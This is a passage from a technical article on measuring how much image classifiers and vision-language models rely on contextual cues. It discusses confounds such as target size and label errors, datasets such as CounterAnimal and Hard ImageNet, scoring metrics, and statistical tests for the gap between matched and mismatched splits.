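Suppose the matched split has 112-pixel targets and the mismatched split has 56-pixel ones, all in the centre of their own backgrounds. Accuracy differs by 27 points between the splits, although the context is the same. Moving the target to the corner lowers accuracy by at most 6 points. For a ResNet-50 trained with more varied image distortions, though, moving an 84-pixel target to the corner of another background lowered accuracy from 33.3 to 20.0 percent.

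Size also changes how much the background matters. Replacing the background lowers the score by 19 points with a large target in the centre and by 30 points with a small one. On the log-odds scale, the effect grows from 0.8 to 1.9, so the lower starting score doesn't fully explain the difference. A single figure for the effect of context is therefore only meaningful for targets of a stated size. The simplest control is to group targets by the share of the image they cover and compare the splits within each group.

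Small targets often appear with strong contextual cues in ordinary photographs. For *Hard ImageNet* (2022), Moayeri, Singla and Feizi collected outlines of the target for 15 ImageNet classes, including skis, snorkels, hockey pucks, sunglasses and the space bar of a keyboard. In an earlier project, people had examined the five internal features that contributed most to each class in one trained network. For these 15 classes, they judged all five features to be about something other than the target.

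Moayeri and colleagues then covered the target in three ways, with a grey shape, a grey box or a tile of nearby background. DeiT, an image classifier trained on all of ImageNet, still gave the original label to more than half of the images under each method. This was several times the rate for a comparison set of 20 more typical classes. (These images no longer contained the target, so the label was wrong even when it matched the original one.)

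The targets in Hard ImageNet were also smaller and farther from the centre than those in the comparison set. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that this makes classifiers favour the surroundings, which is plausible for a hockey puck. But it can't be the whole explanation, because howler monkeys and baseball players are relatively large and central in their photographs. For these classes, classifiers may instead favour the surroundings because dense leaves and baseball fields are very easy to recognize.

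Standard testing code for ImageNet classifiers resizes each photograph and keeps only a square from the middle, which can cut off targets that are off-centre. This removed at most a quarter of any target in the comparison set, but it removed some Hard ImageNet targets completely. A classifier that misses a snorkel in such an image may not have received any of the snorkel's pixels. If this happens more often in one split, it changes the gap, so researchers should check that the target is still visible in the image the classifier receives.

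### Viewpoint, occlusion and clutter

A toaster on a kitchen counter usually faces the camera, while one in a pile of scrap may lie on its side. If classifiers were trained mostly on front views of toasters, the unusual angle lowers their score on the mismatched split and widens the gap between the splits.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, in *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), built a dataset called COVAR to vary such factors separately. They selected 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each target in 20 settings. They then altered each of the 33,000 resulting images in other ways, such as flipping it or generating a new viewpoint.

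The tests used versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so it can choose among labels it wasn't specifically trained to assign. One common version, OpenAI's ViT-B/16, named 52.2 percent of targets correctly in the 20 settings and 26.1 percent after the viewpoint changed. Turning the images upside down lowered the score to 35.2 percent, while mirroring them barely changed it, at 52.3 percent. Another program generated the new viewpoints, and flaws in its images may explain part of the drop to 26.1 percent. Even so, a modest difference in viewpoint between two splits could produce a gap of several percentage points.

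Occlusion, when something hides part of the target, can bias the gap in either direction. A microwave in front of the toaster lowers the matched score and makes the gap too small. A tennis racket may be in full view when a person holds it up but partly hidden in a bag when there is no player, which would make the gap too large.

Models also differ in how they respond to occlusion. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) tested three object detectors on a can as other objects hid more of it. The correlation between confidence and visible area was 0.45 for OWLv2, 0.25 for SAM3 and zero for Grounding DINO. Under heavy occlusion, almost none of the confident detections were on the right can. Grounding DINO often drew a box around the whole cluster, so its high score didn't mean it had found the target. Using the same amount of occlusion in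 both splits therefore doesn't guarantee that it affects two models equally.

Clutter is hard to control because co-occurring objects add to it. Crowding may cancel the benefit of showing an object with the things that usually appear beside it, as may have happened in the Co-occur split. Keeping the number of objects equal across the splits removes most of this problem, but it requires replacing the co-occurring objects rather than removing them.

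### The mix of classes

A gap can also appear when every image is equally easy for its class. Suppose a classifier finds 90 percent of toasters and 50 percent of hair dryers, in both splits. Toasters make up 80 percent of the matched split and 20 percent of the mismatched one. Then

matched score = 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82

mismatched score = 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58.

The gap is 24 points overall but zero within each class. The reverse can also happen. If the mismatched split contains more of the easy class, the overall gap can be zero even when both classes have a real gap.

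The remedy is to score each class separately and weight the classes equally, which gives 70 in both splits here. mAP already does this, because it averages over categories. However, a class with three mismatched photographs then counts as much as one with 300, and a class missing from one split has to be left out of both.

Weighting classes equally doesn't correct for differences between the splits in the mix of objects within a class. "Toaster" covers both two-slice toasters and toaster ovens, which look like small microwaves. If the ovens are harder to recognize and more common away from kitchens, part of the gap for "toaster" comes from the type of toaster rather than the context, which is the same problem as with the total above. This can't be detected from the labels, because both types are labeled "toaster".

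### Missing and misplaced labels

A photograph in the mismatched split can still contain an object that usually appears with the target, such as a kettle, if annotators didn't label it. Annotators can also miss the target itself, and they may do so more often where they don't expect it.

Suppose there are 100 photographs of toasters outside kitchens, and the classifier finds 60 of the toasters. If annotators overlook 20 of the 40 toasters it missed, only 80 photographs enter the mismatched split, and the score rises from 60% to 75%. If the matched score is 80% and that split's labels are complete, the measured gap is 5 points instead of 20. The 20 overlooked photographs may also be used as images without a toaster, where a correct detection counts as a false alarm.

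Methods that use boxes to separate the target from its surroundings are less reliable when the boxes are inaccurate. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes an inspection of several hundred ImageNet images for which a classifier seemed to rely heavily on the area outside the target's box. In some of them, the box covered only part of the target or marked the wrong thing, so the area treated as context included part or all of the target.

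Having several people label each image helps reduce labeling errors. For the Hard ImageNet validation images, Moayeri and colleagues collected five outlines per image and kept the pixels that a majority had marked. This is expensive for a large collection but may be affordable for the mismatched split alone, which is usually small. The annotators should then also check a sample of the matched split, because cleaner labels in only one split would create a new difference between the two.

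### Unfamiliar or misleading?

A toaster on a coral reef lacks the objects that usually appear with it, such as a microwave, but it also has surroundings that the classifier may never have seen in training. Either change could lower the score. A toaster beside a bicycle doesn't have this problem if the training photographs include many bicycles, because only the combination is new.

Hidayat's bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2026), compared familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds in artificial images, each showing a black handwritten digit on a small colour photograph. In training, every digit had its own set of backgrounds, so the background alone was enough to identify the digit. One test shuffled the same backgrounds among the digits, and another used backgrounds that had never appeared in training.

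The table gives accuracy with four backgrounds per digit, for a single small network and for eight networks whose predictions Hidayat averaged.

| Classifier | Shuffled familiar backgrounds | Unseen backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 37.5 | 45.7 |
| Eight networks | 42.1 | 67.6 |

Familiar backgrounds did more harm than new ones, presumably because they pointed to a particular wrong digit. Averaging the eight networks also helped much less on familiar backgrounds. The networks had all learned the same backgrounds and probably made the same mistakes on them. Their errors on new backgrounds may have differed and partly cancelled.

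Hidayat checked whether the networks were following the background by counting how often they answered with the digit the background had belonged to in training. With eight backgrounds per digit, this follow rate was 26.9 percent for one network and 16.3 percent for eight, while accuracy was 71.3 and 88.4 percent. The two figures for eight networks add up to more than 100 percent, so the shuffle must have left some digits on their own backgrounds. The shuffled split is therefore not entirely mismatched, and even a perfect classifier would have a follow rate above zero.

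Hidayat warns that the two tests aren't directly comparable, since unseen backgrounds remove the cue but also introduce new images. Shuffling keeps the backgrounds familiar but measures the effect of a misleading cue rather than a missing one. To measure the effect of a missing cue on familiar backgrounds, one could train the classifier on some backgrounds that appear equally often with every digit, and test on those. For toasters, the equivalent is an object that is common in the training photographs and appears equally often with every class.

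### Splits chosen by a model's errors

Researchers sometimes choose the hard images by running a classifier and selecting the ones it misclassifies. This exaggerates the accuracy gap between the splits for that classifier and makes other classifiers look better by comparison.

Suppose classifiers A and B each get 700 of 1,000 photographs right, and neither uses context. We call the photographs that A gets right "easy" and the rest "hard".

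| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy (A right)** | 550 | 150 | 700 |
| **Hard (A wrong)** | 150 | 150 | 300 |

A scores 100 percent on the easy photographs and 0 percent on the hard ones, a gap of 100 points. B scores 78.6 and 50.0 percent, a gap of 28.6 points. B looks far less dependent on context than A, although the two are equally accurate and the split has nothing to do with context. If B had been used to choose the photographs, A would look far less dependent than B.

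Choosing whole groups of photographs, such as all polar bears on snow, weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Chance errors average out within a group, but the largest drops are still partly due to the chosen model's chance errors. The same applies to choosing classes or pairs of objects with one classifier, as Singh and colleagues did.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared the gaps of different models class by class and found an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of diverse models. If we choose classes where one model's gap is one standard deviation above its average, we should therefore expect another model's gap on those classes to be about 0.69 standard deviations above its own average. The models largely share their weak classes, but choosing classes by one model's gap still inflates that model's gap more than the other's. Some of the correlation may come from photographs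 that are difficult for every model for reasons other than context.

The best protection is to choose the split using one set of photographs and measure the gap on another, preferably with models that weren't used to choose it. Bersch and colleagues faced a related problem because they tested some of the same classifiers they had used to define the distance between objects and backgrounds. When they repeated the analysis with distances from separately pretrained models, accuracy still fell as distance increased.

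### How much of the CounterAnimal gap comes from the background?

CounterAnimal, a 2024 dataset, illustrates several of these problems. It contains photographs of animals from 45 ImageNet classes, divided into two splits. The "common" or easy split shows the animals in usual surroundings, such as polar bears on snow, and the "counter" or hard split shows them in less usual surroundings, such as polar bears on dirt. According to *SwordBench* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses the photographs, the CounterAnimal paper took CLIP's lower score on the hard split as evidence that CLIP relies partly on the background.

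Agarwal and colleagues object that the division into easy and hard was based on CLIP's own accuracy, and that a drop in accuracy doesn't reveal its cause. They examined the errors of CLIP ViT-B/16 as follows:

1. They grouped similar patches of each image into clusters.
2. They blocked one cluster at a time inside the model and recorded how much the match with the predicted label fell.
3. They used the drops to draw a map of the regions that supported the prediction.
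4. They counted an error as background-driven if the map overlapped more with the background than with the animal.
5. For the other errors, they asked a language model whether the predicted and correct animals look alike, as a jaguar and a cheetah do.

CLIP misclassified 32.1 percent of the easy images and 46.6 percent of the hard ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Background-driven errors made up 6.23 percent in the easy split and 7.26 percent in the hard one. Confusions between similar-looking animals made up 60.4 percent. These must be shares of the errors rather than of all images, since CLIP got fewer than half of the images wrong in either split.

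We can convert them into shares of all images:

easy: 0.0623 × 32.1 = 2.0 percent

hard: 0.0726 × 46.6 = 3.4 percent.

By this count, background-driven errors explain 1.4 of the 14.5 points, or about a tenth of the gap.

That is probably too low. The map shows which regions support the wrong answer, and this can be the animal even when the background determined the answer. For example, a classifier might struggle to distinguish a polar bear from a pale brown bear and rely on snow to choose between them. On dirt it answers "brown bear", and the map correctly highlights the bear. Agarwal and colleagues would count this as a confusion between similar animals, although the classifier would have been right on snow.

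Their COVAR results are more useful for telling confounds apart. When the viewpoint changed, the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 halved, but the share of its errors driven by the background rose only from 15.6 to 16.8 percent. When the target became smaller, accuracy fell by about as much, but the share rose to 33.9 percent. Both changes therefore seem to make the target harder to recognize, but only the smaller size seems to make the background more influential.

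Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* They removed the background from both CounterAnimal splits by cutting out the animal with a segmentation program, enlarging it and placing it on grey. For a larger version of CLIP, the gap between the splits fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. They conclude that the common images may be 8 to 10 points easier for reasons other than the background.

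Cropping and enlarging the animals also made their size and position more alike in the two splits, so the background doesn't account for all of the 6.5 points that disappeared. The remaining 8.5 points could partly reflect differences in cut-out quality, if the program outlines animals less accurately in unusual surroundings.

Rubinstein and colleagues also chose the cut-out that gave the highest probability for the correct label, which a real system couldn't do. This seems to have mattered little, because a method that didn't use the label left a gap of 8.8 points. With AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts a mask marking the region to emphasize, the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. AlphaCLIP still receives the whole photograph, so the background can still affect its answer. The result on grey is therefore the better estimate of the gap without a background.

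The two estimates of the background's contribution to the CounterAnimal gap are about 10 percent and 43 percent, based on different versions of CLIP and different definitions. In both cases, more than half of the gap comes from something else.

### Matching, stratifying and reweighting

If researchers have measured a confound, they can adjust for it without editing any images. The example with toasters and hair dryers shows what this costs. Suppose the matched split has 400 photographs and the mismatched split has 100:

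| | Matched split | Mismatched split |
|---|---|---|
| **Toasters** | 320 | 20 |
| **Hair dryers** | 80 | 80 |

*Matching* keeps only photographs that have a counterpart in the other split. Here it keeps 20 toasters and 80 hair dryers on each side. The classifier then scores 58 on both splits, which removes the false gap of 24 points, but matching discards 300 of the 400 photographs in the matched split. Matching on size as well would discard more, because each remaining toaster would need a counterpart of similar size.

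*Stratification* keeps all 500 photographs. It computes one gap for toasters and another for hair dryers, then averages them with weights chosen in advance. But the gap for toasters still depends on only 20 mismatched photographs, so if toasters get most of the weight, those 20 largely determine the result.

*Reweighting* also keeps everything, but counts some photographs more than others until both splits have the same mix. A common measure of the cost is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted photographs that would give about the same precision:

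effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

We could reweight the mismatched split to give it the matched split's 80:20 mix of toasters to hair dryers. Each of its 20 toasters would get a weight of 4 and each of its 80 hair dryers a weight of 0.25. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to 325, so the effective sample size of these 100 scarce photographs would be only 10,000 / 325, or about 31.

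Reweighting the larger split loses less precision. Giving the matched photographs the 20:80 mix reduces their effective number from 400 to about 123 and leaves all 100 mismatched ones at full weight, which is slightly better than the 100 on each side that matching provides. However, the result is the gap for a collection made up mostly of hair dryers. If the gap differs between the two classes, a collection with a different mix would give a different result.

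All three methods run out of photographs quickly as the number of confounds grows. Two classes, three sizes, two positions and two levels of occlusion make 24 combinations, with an average of about four mismatched photographs in each. Some combinations will be empty, and weighting can't fill them. The researcher then has to merge categories, drop the affected targets or collect more images.

Regression can get more from the same data by assuming, for example, that size has the same effect on log-odds in both splits. Results from *Corner Cases* suggest that this assumption can be wrong, since the background mattered more when targets were small. Bersch and colleagues could adjust for size and position more reliably because they could place the same object on many backgrounds.

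Whether to adjust for a difference depends on what the test is meant to measure. To measure dependence on the microwave, the size and visibility of the toasters should be the same in both splits. But if a warehouse operator wants to know how often a classifier will miss the toasters on its shelves, and those toasters are small and half hidden, the test should include toasters like that.

Adjustment also works only for confounds that someone has recorded. COCO's outlines let researchers match targets by size, but its labels don't give the viewpoint or distinguish a toaster from a toaster oven. To control for these differences, researchers can relabel the photographs or compare edited versions of the same photograph, as Shetty and colleagues did when their two splits suggested no problem.

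## How should the gap be scored, and how certain is it?

Even if the toasters in both splits are equally easy to recognize, the choice of score can produce a gap. Suppose a classifier gives every image a number for "toaster" and answers "toaster" when the number is above some threshold. We can then score its answers in several ways:

| Score | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
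| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | If 1 percent of images show toasters, never answering "toaster" scores 99 percent |
| Recall | Share of toasters found | Always answering "toaster" scores 100 percent |
| Precision | Share of "toaster" answers that are right | A single correct "toaster" answer scores 100 percent |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | It depends on the threshold and on how common toasters are |
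| Average precision (AP) | Average precision along a ranked list | It needs no threshold but still depends on how common toasters are |

To compute AP, we sort the images from the highest number to the lowest, calculate the precision up to and including each toaster, and average the results. If the only two toasters rank first and third, AP is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or about 0.83.

### When rarity lowers the score

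Suppose a classifier finds 80 percent of toasters and gives a false alarm on 5 percent of the other images. We test it on two sets of 10,000 images:

| | Half show toasters | 1 percent show toasters |
|---|---|---|
| Toasters found | 4,000 of 5,000 | 80 of 100 |
| False alarms | 250 of 5,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 94% | 14% |
| F1 | 86% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 94.9% |

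The classifier behaves identically in both sets, yet precision falls by 80 points and accuracy rises by 7. AP is an average of precisions, so it falls too. If toasters are common in the matched split and rare in the mismatched one, there will be a gap in AP even if the classifier does not depend on microwaves.

This affects the 41.7-point gap that Singh and colleagues found, because their co-occur and exclusive distributions, as Kim and colleagues rebuilt them, share the same negatives (images without the target). The co-occur distribution has 984 ski images and the exclusive distribution has only 9, so the proportion of images with skis is about 107 times as high in the co-occur distribution.

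In a rough model, the rarity of ski images could explain a little under half of the 88.7-point gap for skis. The model assumes that the classifier's scores for images with and without skis form two bell curves of equal width, and that the presence of a person makes no difference. If the curves are far enough apart to give the reported AP of 91.5 with 984 ski images, the same classifier would average an AP of about 50 with only 9, compared with the reported 2.8. Curves of another shape would change rarity's share of the gap.

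Rarity can't explain the whole result, because some pairs have nearly equal counts. The test set has 1,449 images of cups with a dining table and 1,514 without one, and AP still fell from 68.1 to 33.0. For clocks with and without a building, the counts are 835 and 840, and AP fell from 84.5 to 49.6.

However, the largest gaps come from the most lopsided pairs. Six of the 20 pairs have more than 20 co-occur images for every exclusive one, and their average gap is 70 points. Another six have at least as many exclusive images as co-occur ones, and their average gap is 20 points (30 without toasters and hair driers, which the classifier hardly recognized in either distribution). Part of this difference may be real, since pairs that are lopsided in the test images were usually lopsided in training too, which made the classifier more likely to learn to rely on the companion.

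One remedy is to draw 9 of the 984 images at random, compute AP, and repeat this many times to get a fair matched score. Another is to calculate precision for a stated share of toasters, π:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate).

Recall is an attractive alternative because it doesn't depend on how common the target is. Singh and colleagues used a version of it, top-3 recall, for clothing. But in a co-occur image the companion's label is also correct and can take one of the three places, which may lower the matched score and make the gap too small.

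### Worse recognition or a shifted threshold?

Recall ignores false alarms, so it can't show why a classifier finds fewer toasters in the mismatched split. Here are some invented results for pictures with a microwave, and two possible results for pictures without one:

| Pictures | Toasters found | False alarms | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a microwave | 90% | 20% | 36 |
| Without, possibility A | 60% | 4% | 36 |
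| Without, possibility B | 60% | 20% | 6 |

The odds ratio measures how well the classifier distinguishes pictures with toasters from pictures without them. In the first row, the odds of answering "toaster" are 90 to 10, or 9, when the picture has a toaster and 20 to 80, or 0.25, when it doesn't. The odds ratio is 9 divided by 0.25, or 36.

Recall falls by 30 points in both A and B. In A, the classifier distinguishes pictures with toasters from those without as well as before, but it predicts "toaster" less often for both. The microwave has the same effect as lowering the threshold, as we would expect if the classifier treats it as evidence of a toaster. In B, the classifier is worse at telling the two kinds of picture apart, perhaps because the toasters outside kitchens are smaller. The microwave doesn't cause false alarms in B, so B is weaker evidence that the classifier uses it as a cue.

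We can't distinguish A from B using only the toaster pictures. We also need pictures without toasters, some with microwaves and some without, to compare how often a classifier falsely detects a toaster in each group.

A metric that needs no threshold, such as average precision (AP), doesn't fully solve this problem. If both splits share the same negatives, as in the ski example, a classifier that gives lower scores to images of skis without a person will rank them below more of those negatives, and AP will fall.

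A fixed threshold makes the ambiguity worse. Gairola and colleagues compute F1 for DINOv3 at a threshold of 0.5, so part of its gap of up to 40.6 points could come from scores that fell below 0.5 but still ranked the objects correctly. Repeating the test at several thresholds would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of threshold.

### Showing the context without the target

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a large test of this kind, Spurious ImageNet. The dataset has 75 photographs for each of 100 ImageNet classes. Each photograph shows something that often appears with the class object, such as a bird feeder for "hummingbird" or graffiti for "freight car", but not the object itself. Two people checked every image.

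They scored classifiers by the area under the curve (AUC). For hummingbirds, this is the chance that a classifier assigns a higher "hummingbird" probability to a random hummingbird photograph than to a random photograph from the feeder set. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Unlike AP, AUC doesn't depend on how many images of each kind there are. For the models in their main comparison, which are now outdated, the average AUC over the 100 classes ranged from 0.63 to 0.94.

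These numbers don't measure how often an ordinary bird feeder causes a false alarm. Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers gave it the wrong label, so the dataset consists of unusually misleading images. It also has no comparison group of images with neither the feeder nor the bird.

The list of labels also matters. Standard ImageNet has no label for bird feeders, so a classifier that must choose one of its 1,000 labels can't label a bird feeder correctly, and "hummingbird" may be among the least bad choices. One model scored 0.850 when trained only on standard ImageNet and 0.917 when first trained on a larger version that includes bird feeders, though the extra training may have helped in other ways too.

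Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, avoided the forced choice by asking yes-or-no questions. They tested multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, and measured all four combinations of target and cue:

1. GPT-4, a language model, suggests up to 32 objects or background elements that often accompany the target.
2. A detector, OWLv2, ranks the images by how confidently it finds each suggested cue.
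3. The tested model sees the images at the top and bottom of each ranking (100 at each end for COCO) and answers three differently worded questions about whether the target is there.
4. For each target, they keep the cue with the largest gap.

Hosseini and colleagues do this once with images that contain the target and again with images that don't. For the target "bird" and the model LLaVA, the most misleading cue was again a feeder. People agreed with the detector about whether a cue was present in 93 percent of the COCO images they checked. Hosseini and colleagues also dropped keyboards, dining tables and sports balls from the false-alarm test because COCO's annotators had often left them unlabelled.

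The newest model they tested, Qwen3.5-9B, gave these shares of "yes" answers on COCO:

| | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Target present** | 96.9% | 86.4% |
| **Target absent** | 6.8% | 0.3% |

The odds ratio is about 430 with the cue and 2,100 without it. So the model doesn't seem worse at telling the two kinds of image apart when the cue is missing, and the pattern looks more like possibility A than B. The comparison is rough because the numbers are averages over classes and the two rows can use different cues for the same target.

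Another of their experiments shows how misleading recall can be. When they told LLaVA to focus on key details and avoid misleading background cues, its recall on images without the cue rose from 85.2 to 91.2 percent. But its false alarm rate also rose, from 2.1 to 5.8 percent on images without the cue and from 12.5 to 24.6 percent on images with it. The instruction seems mainly to have made the model more likely to say yes.

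### Points, ratios or log-odds?

A gap is usually a difference in percentage points, but these are hard to compare when one classifier is close to 100 percent. Take two invented classifiers:

| | Matched | Mismatched | Difference | Ratio of errors | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 98% | 94% | 4 points | 3.0 | 1.14 |
| Classifier B | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 1.3 | 0.44 |

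B loses more toasters when the context changes, so the difference in percentage points is the right measure for someone who has to deal with the missed toasters. But A's errors triple, and its drop in log-odds is more than twice B's. Log-odds are better for estimating how much the context contributes to the decision, because A has so little room to improve that a helpful cue can add only a few points.

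Ratios can be very unstable when the smaller number is close to zero. Hosseini and colleagues report that cues increased GPT-4o-mini's false alarms 26-fold on ImageNet, from 0.2 to 5.2 percent. On COCO, the rate rose from 1.4 to 11.2 percent, only an 8-fold increase but almost twice as many percentage points. Because the published rates are rounded, the true ImageNet ratio could be anywhere between about 21 and 35. Log-odds have a similar weakness, and are infinite if the classifier makes no errors (a common fix is to add half an image to each count). Reporting both raw scores is safest, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they need.

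Rescaling doesn't make different types of score comparable. Gairola and colleagues report gaps for existing models on COCO that range from 5.4 points for a Co-DINO detector to 11.0 for OpenCLIP, which matches images with text. The Co-DINO gap is a difference in AP for drawing boxes and the OpenCLIP gap is a difference in mAP for naming objects, so OpenCLIP isn't necessarily twice as dependent on context. For this reason, Gairola and colleagues compare results only within a family of models.

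### The average class and the worst class

An average over classes can hide a class that the classifier always gets wrong when the usual co-occurring object is absent. Reporting the lowest-scoring class avoids this, but that class is often the one with the fewest images or an unlucky sample of them.

The two runs of the COCO-Stuff experiment illustrate the problem. They used the same recipe and pairs, but the exclusive AP for individual targets differed considerably:

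| Target without a person | Singh and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball glove | 12.3 | 2.2 |
| Sports ball | 12.1 | 3.2 |
| Skateboard | 14.8 | 21.1 |
| Skis | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Mean of all 20 targets | 24.5 | 23.9 |

The mean changed by 0.6 points, while the score for baseball gloves changed by 10.1. The class with the largest gap also changed, from skis to baseball gloves. The average of the worst quarter of classes is a more stable summary than the largest gap, and is best reported with each class's score and image count.

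### How many images are enough?

If a classifier gets a share *p* of *n* independent images right, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

COCO-Stuff has 29 training photographs that show skis without a person. A score of 50 percent on 29 images has a margin of error of ±18 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 68 percent. The test set has 9 such photographs, which widens the margin to about ±33 points. A margin of ±5 points requires about 385 images.

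The interval for the gap has to include the uncertainty of both splits:

margin of the gap = √(matched margin² + mismatched margin²).

If the matched split has 984 images and a score of 90 percent, the margin on that score is only ±1.9 points. The gap still has a margin of ±18 points because the mismatched split has only 29 images, so collecting more matched images would barely reduce it.

The simple formula fails for extreme scores. If a classifier gets all 9 images right, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, which is absurd. The Wilson interval, which is designed to work better with small samples, runs from 70 to 100 percent.

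### Resampling images and classes

The intervals for AP and F1 have no equally simple formula, but *bootstrapping* works for most scores. We build a new matched split by drawing images at random from the old one, putting each image back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. We do the same for the mismatched split, compute the gap, and repeat a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of the gaps.

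The bootstrap can't correct for having too few images. If a class has only one mismatched image, every resample within that class contains the same image, so the class appears to have no uncertainty. This can happen in the COCO splits of Gairola and colleagues, which accept an atypical partner even if only one validation image shows it with the target.

We also have to resample independent units, which may not be single images. In Animals with Attributes, people labelled each kind of animal rather than each photograph, and the test set contains only ten kinds. Kim and colleagues list 874 exclusive test images for each of four attributes, so these are probably all photographs of the same kind of animal. Results on one kind of animal are very weak evidence of how the classifier handles others, even though the formula gives a margin of only ±3 points for 874 images at 50 percent.

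Resampling images estimates how much the gap might change with other photographs of the same classes, and resampling the classes as well extends the estimate to other classes. The 20 gaps reported by Singh and colleagues range from −2.6 to 88.7 points. Their mean is 41.7, with a margin of about ±11 from this spread alone. That interval applies only to classes chosen in the same way, as pairs on which a classifier did badly.

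Neither kind of resampling includes the effect of retraining the classifier. The 10-point change for baseball gloves occurred on the same test photographs, so it must come from differences in training or implementation. To draw conclusions about a training method, researchers need to train several classifiers and include the variation between them.

### Paired tests for edited images

Edited images allow a more precise comparison, because each photograph appears in both splits. Suppose we have 200 photographs of toasters, and we make one version with the microwave erased and another with a sham edit that leaves it in place:

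| | Right without the microwave | Wrong without the microwave |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the microwave** | 148 | 22 |
| **Wrong with the microwave** | 2 | 28 |

The classifier recognizes 170 toasters (85 percent) with the microwave and 150 (75 percent) without it. If the two splits used unrelated photographs, the 10-point gap would have a margin of error of ±7.8 points. But 176 photographs gave the same result in both versions, so the gap comes entirely from the other 24. Taking the pairing into account reduces the margin to ±4.6 points. With unrelated photographs, we would need about 570 in each split to get the same margin.

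McNemar's test uses these 24 photographs. If the microwave made no difference, each would be equally likely to change in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 2 would then happen about 4 times in 100,000.

For AP, we can keep the pairs together in a bootstrap by resampling photographs and including both versions of each. If one photograph has ten edited versions, these should also stay together, because they aren't ten independent images. Pairing removes differences between photographs, but not a flaw that the editing adds to only one version, so the sham edit is still necessary.

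### Testing many pairs

The 80 COCO categories form 3,160 pairs. If we tested all of them at the usual 5 percent level and the classifier depended on none, we would still expect about 158 to look significant.

The Bonferroni correction divides 5 percent by the number of tests, which gives a level of about 0.0016 percent here. It keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5 percent but makes real effects hard to detect. For a mismatched split of 29 images at 50 percent, the gap would have to be about 40 points instead of 18. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 5 percent times its rank divided by the number of tests, and accepts every result up to that point. On average, at most 5 percent of the accepted findings should be false, provided that the tests are independent or related in certain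 ways. This procedure is often better for a first search, since a few false findings do little harm if somebody checks them later.

Neither correction adjusts the size of the gaps, so if we test many cues and report the largest gap, it will usually be too large. Suppose a model recognizes 92 percent of targets whether or not a cue is present, and we compare 100 images with each cue to 100 without it. Each gap then has a standard error of about 3.8 points, and the largest of 32 independent gaps would average about 8 points by chance.

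This matters for *SpurLens*, which keeps the largest gap for each target. Qwen3.5-9B's average gap on COCO images with the target was 10.5 points. Chance probably explains much less than 8 of those points, because filters remove some of the 32 suggested cues, related cues such as "road" and "street" give similar gaps, and each image's score averages three questions. Hosseini and colleagues also compared their gaps with a random baseline and concluded that the signals were real. The average gap is still probably somewhat inflated.

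Singh and colleagues had the same problem with Animals with Attributes, because they chose the 20 most biased pairs using the same test images they used for scoring. It is safer to choose the pairs on separate images, as they did for COCO-Stuff. When there are too few images to set some aside, one can choose the pairs on one half, measure the gap on the other, then swap the halves and average the two gaps.

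## When does a gap show that the classifier relies on a shortcut?

Suppose a classifier finds 90 percent of the toasters that stand beside a microwave and 70 percent of those that don't. The argument from this gap to a shortcut has five steps:

1. The two splits differ only in whether the microwave is there.
2. The score is lower without the microwave.
3. So the classifier uses the microwave to recognize toasters.
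4. Using the microwave in this way is a shortcut.
5. So the classifier relies on a shortcut.

If the toaster photographs in the two splits differ only in whether a microwave is present, and the gap is larger than chance would produce, the classifier's answers must depend on the microwave somehow. Real photographs rarely meet the first condition exactly, because toasters without a microwave often differ in size, viewpoint or setting too.

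Bersch and colleagues consider another explanation, that a classifier might fail on objects in unusual surroundings because it finds evidence of the object in many parts of the image but doesn't combine it into the right answer. Such a classifier could depend on familiar surroundings, and do worse without them, even if it had not learned a rule such as "a microwave means a toaster".

A gap alone does not show that using the microwave is a shortcut, because even the most accurate classifier possible can have one.

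### A gap from the best possible rule

Suppose every picture shows either a toaster or a hair dryer, with both equally common. The object's appearance points to the right label in 80 percent of pictures, perhaps because many are blurry. The context (kitchen or bathroom objects) points to the right label in 90 percent. Errors in the two cues are independent. An *ideal observer* knows these percentages and always gives the more probable label.

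Pictures are difficult only when the cues conflict. Context is right and appearance wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 percent of all pictures, and the reverse in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 percent. Context is right in 18 of every 26 conflicts, or 69 percent, so the best rule is to always follow context.

Here, a mismatched picture is one whose context points to the other label. This observer gets every matched picture right and every mismatched one wrong, so the gap is 100 points, the largest possible. Yet the observer is right 90 percent of the time overall, compared with only 80 percent using appearance alone.

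Now suppose a better camera raises the reliability of appearance to 95 percent. The best rule is then to follow appearance whenever the cues conflict, and the gap disappears:

| Reliability of appearance | Log-odds from appearance | Log-odds from context | Matched | Mismatched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | ±1.4 | ±2.2 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 95% | ±2.9 | ±2.2 | 95 | 95 | 0 |

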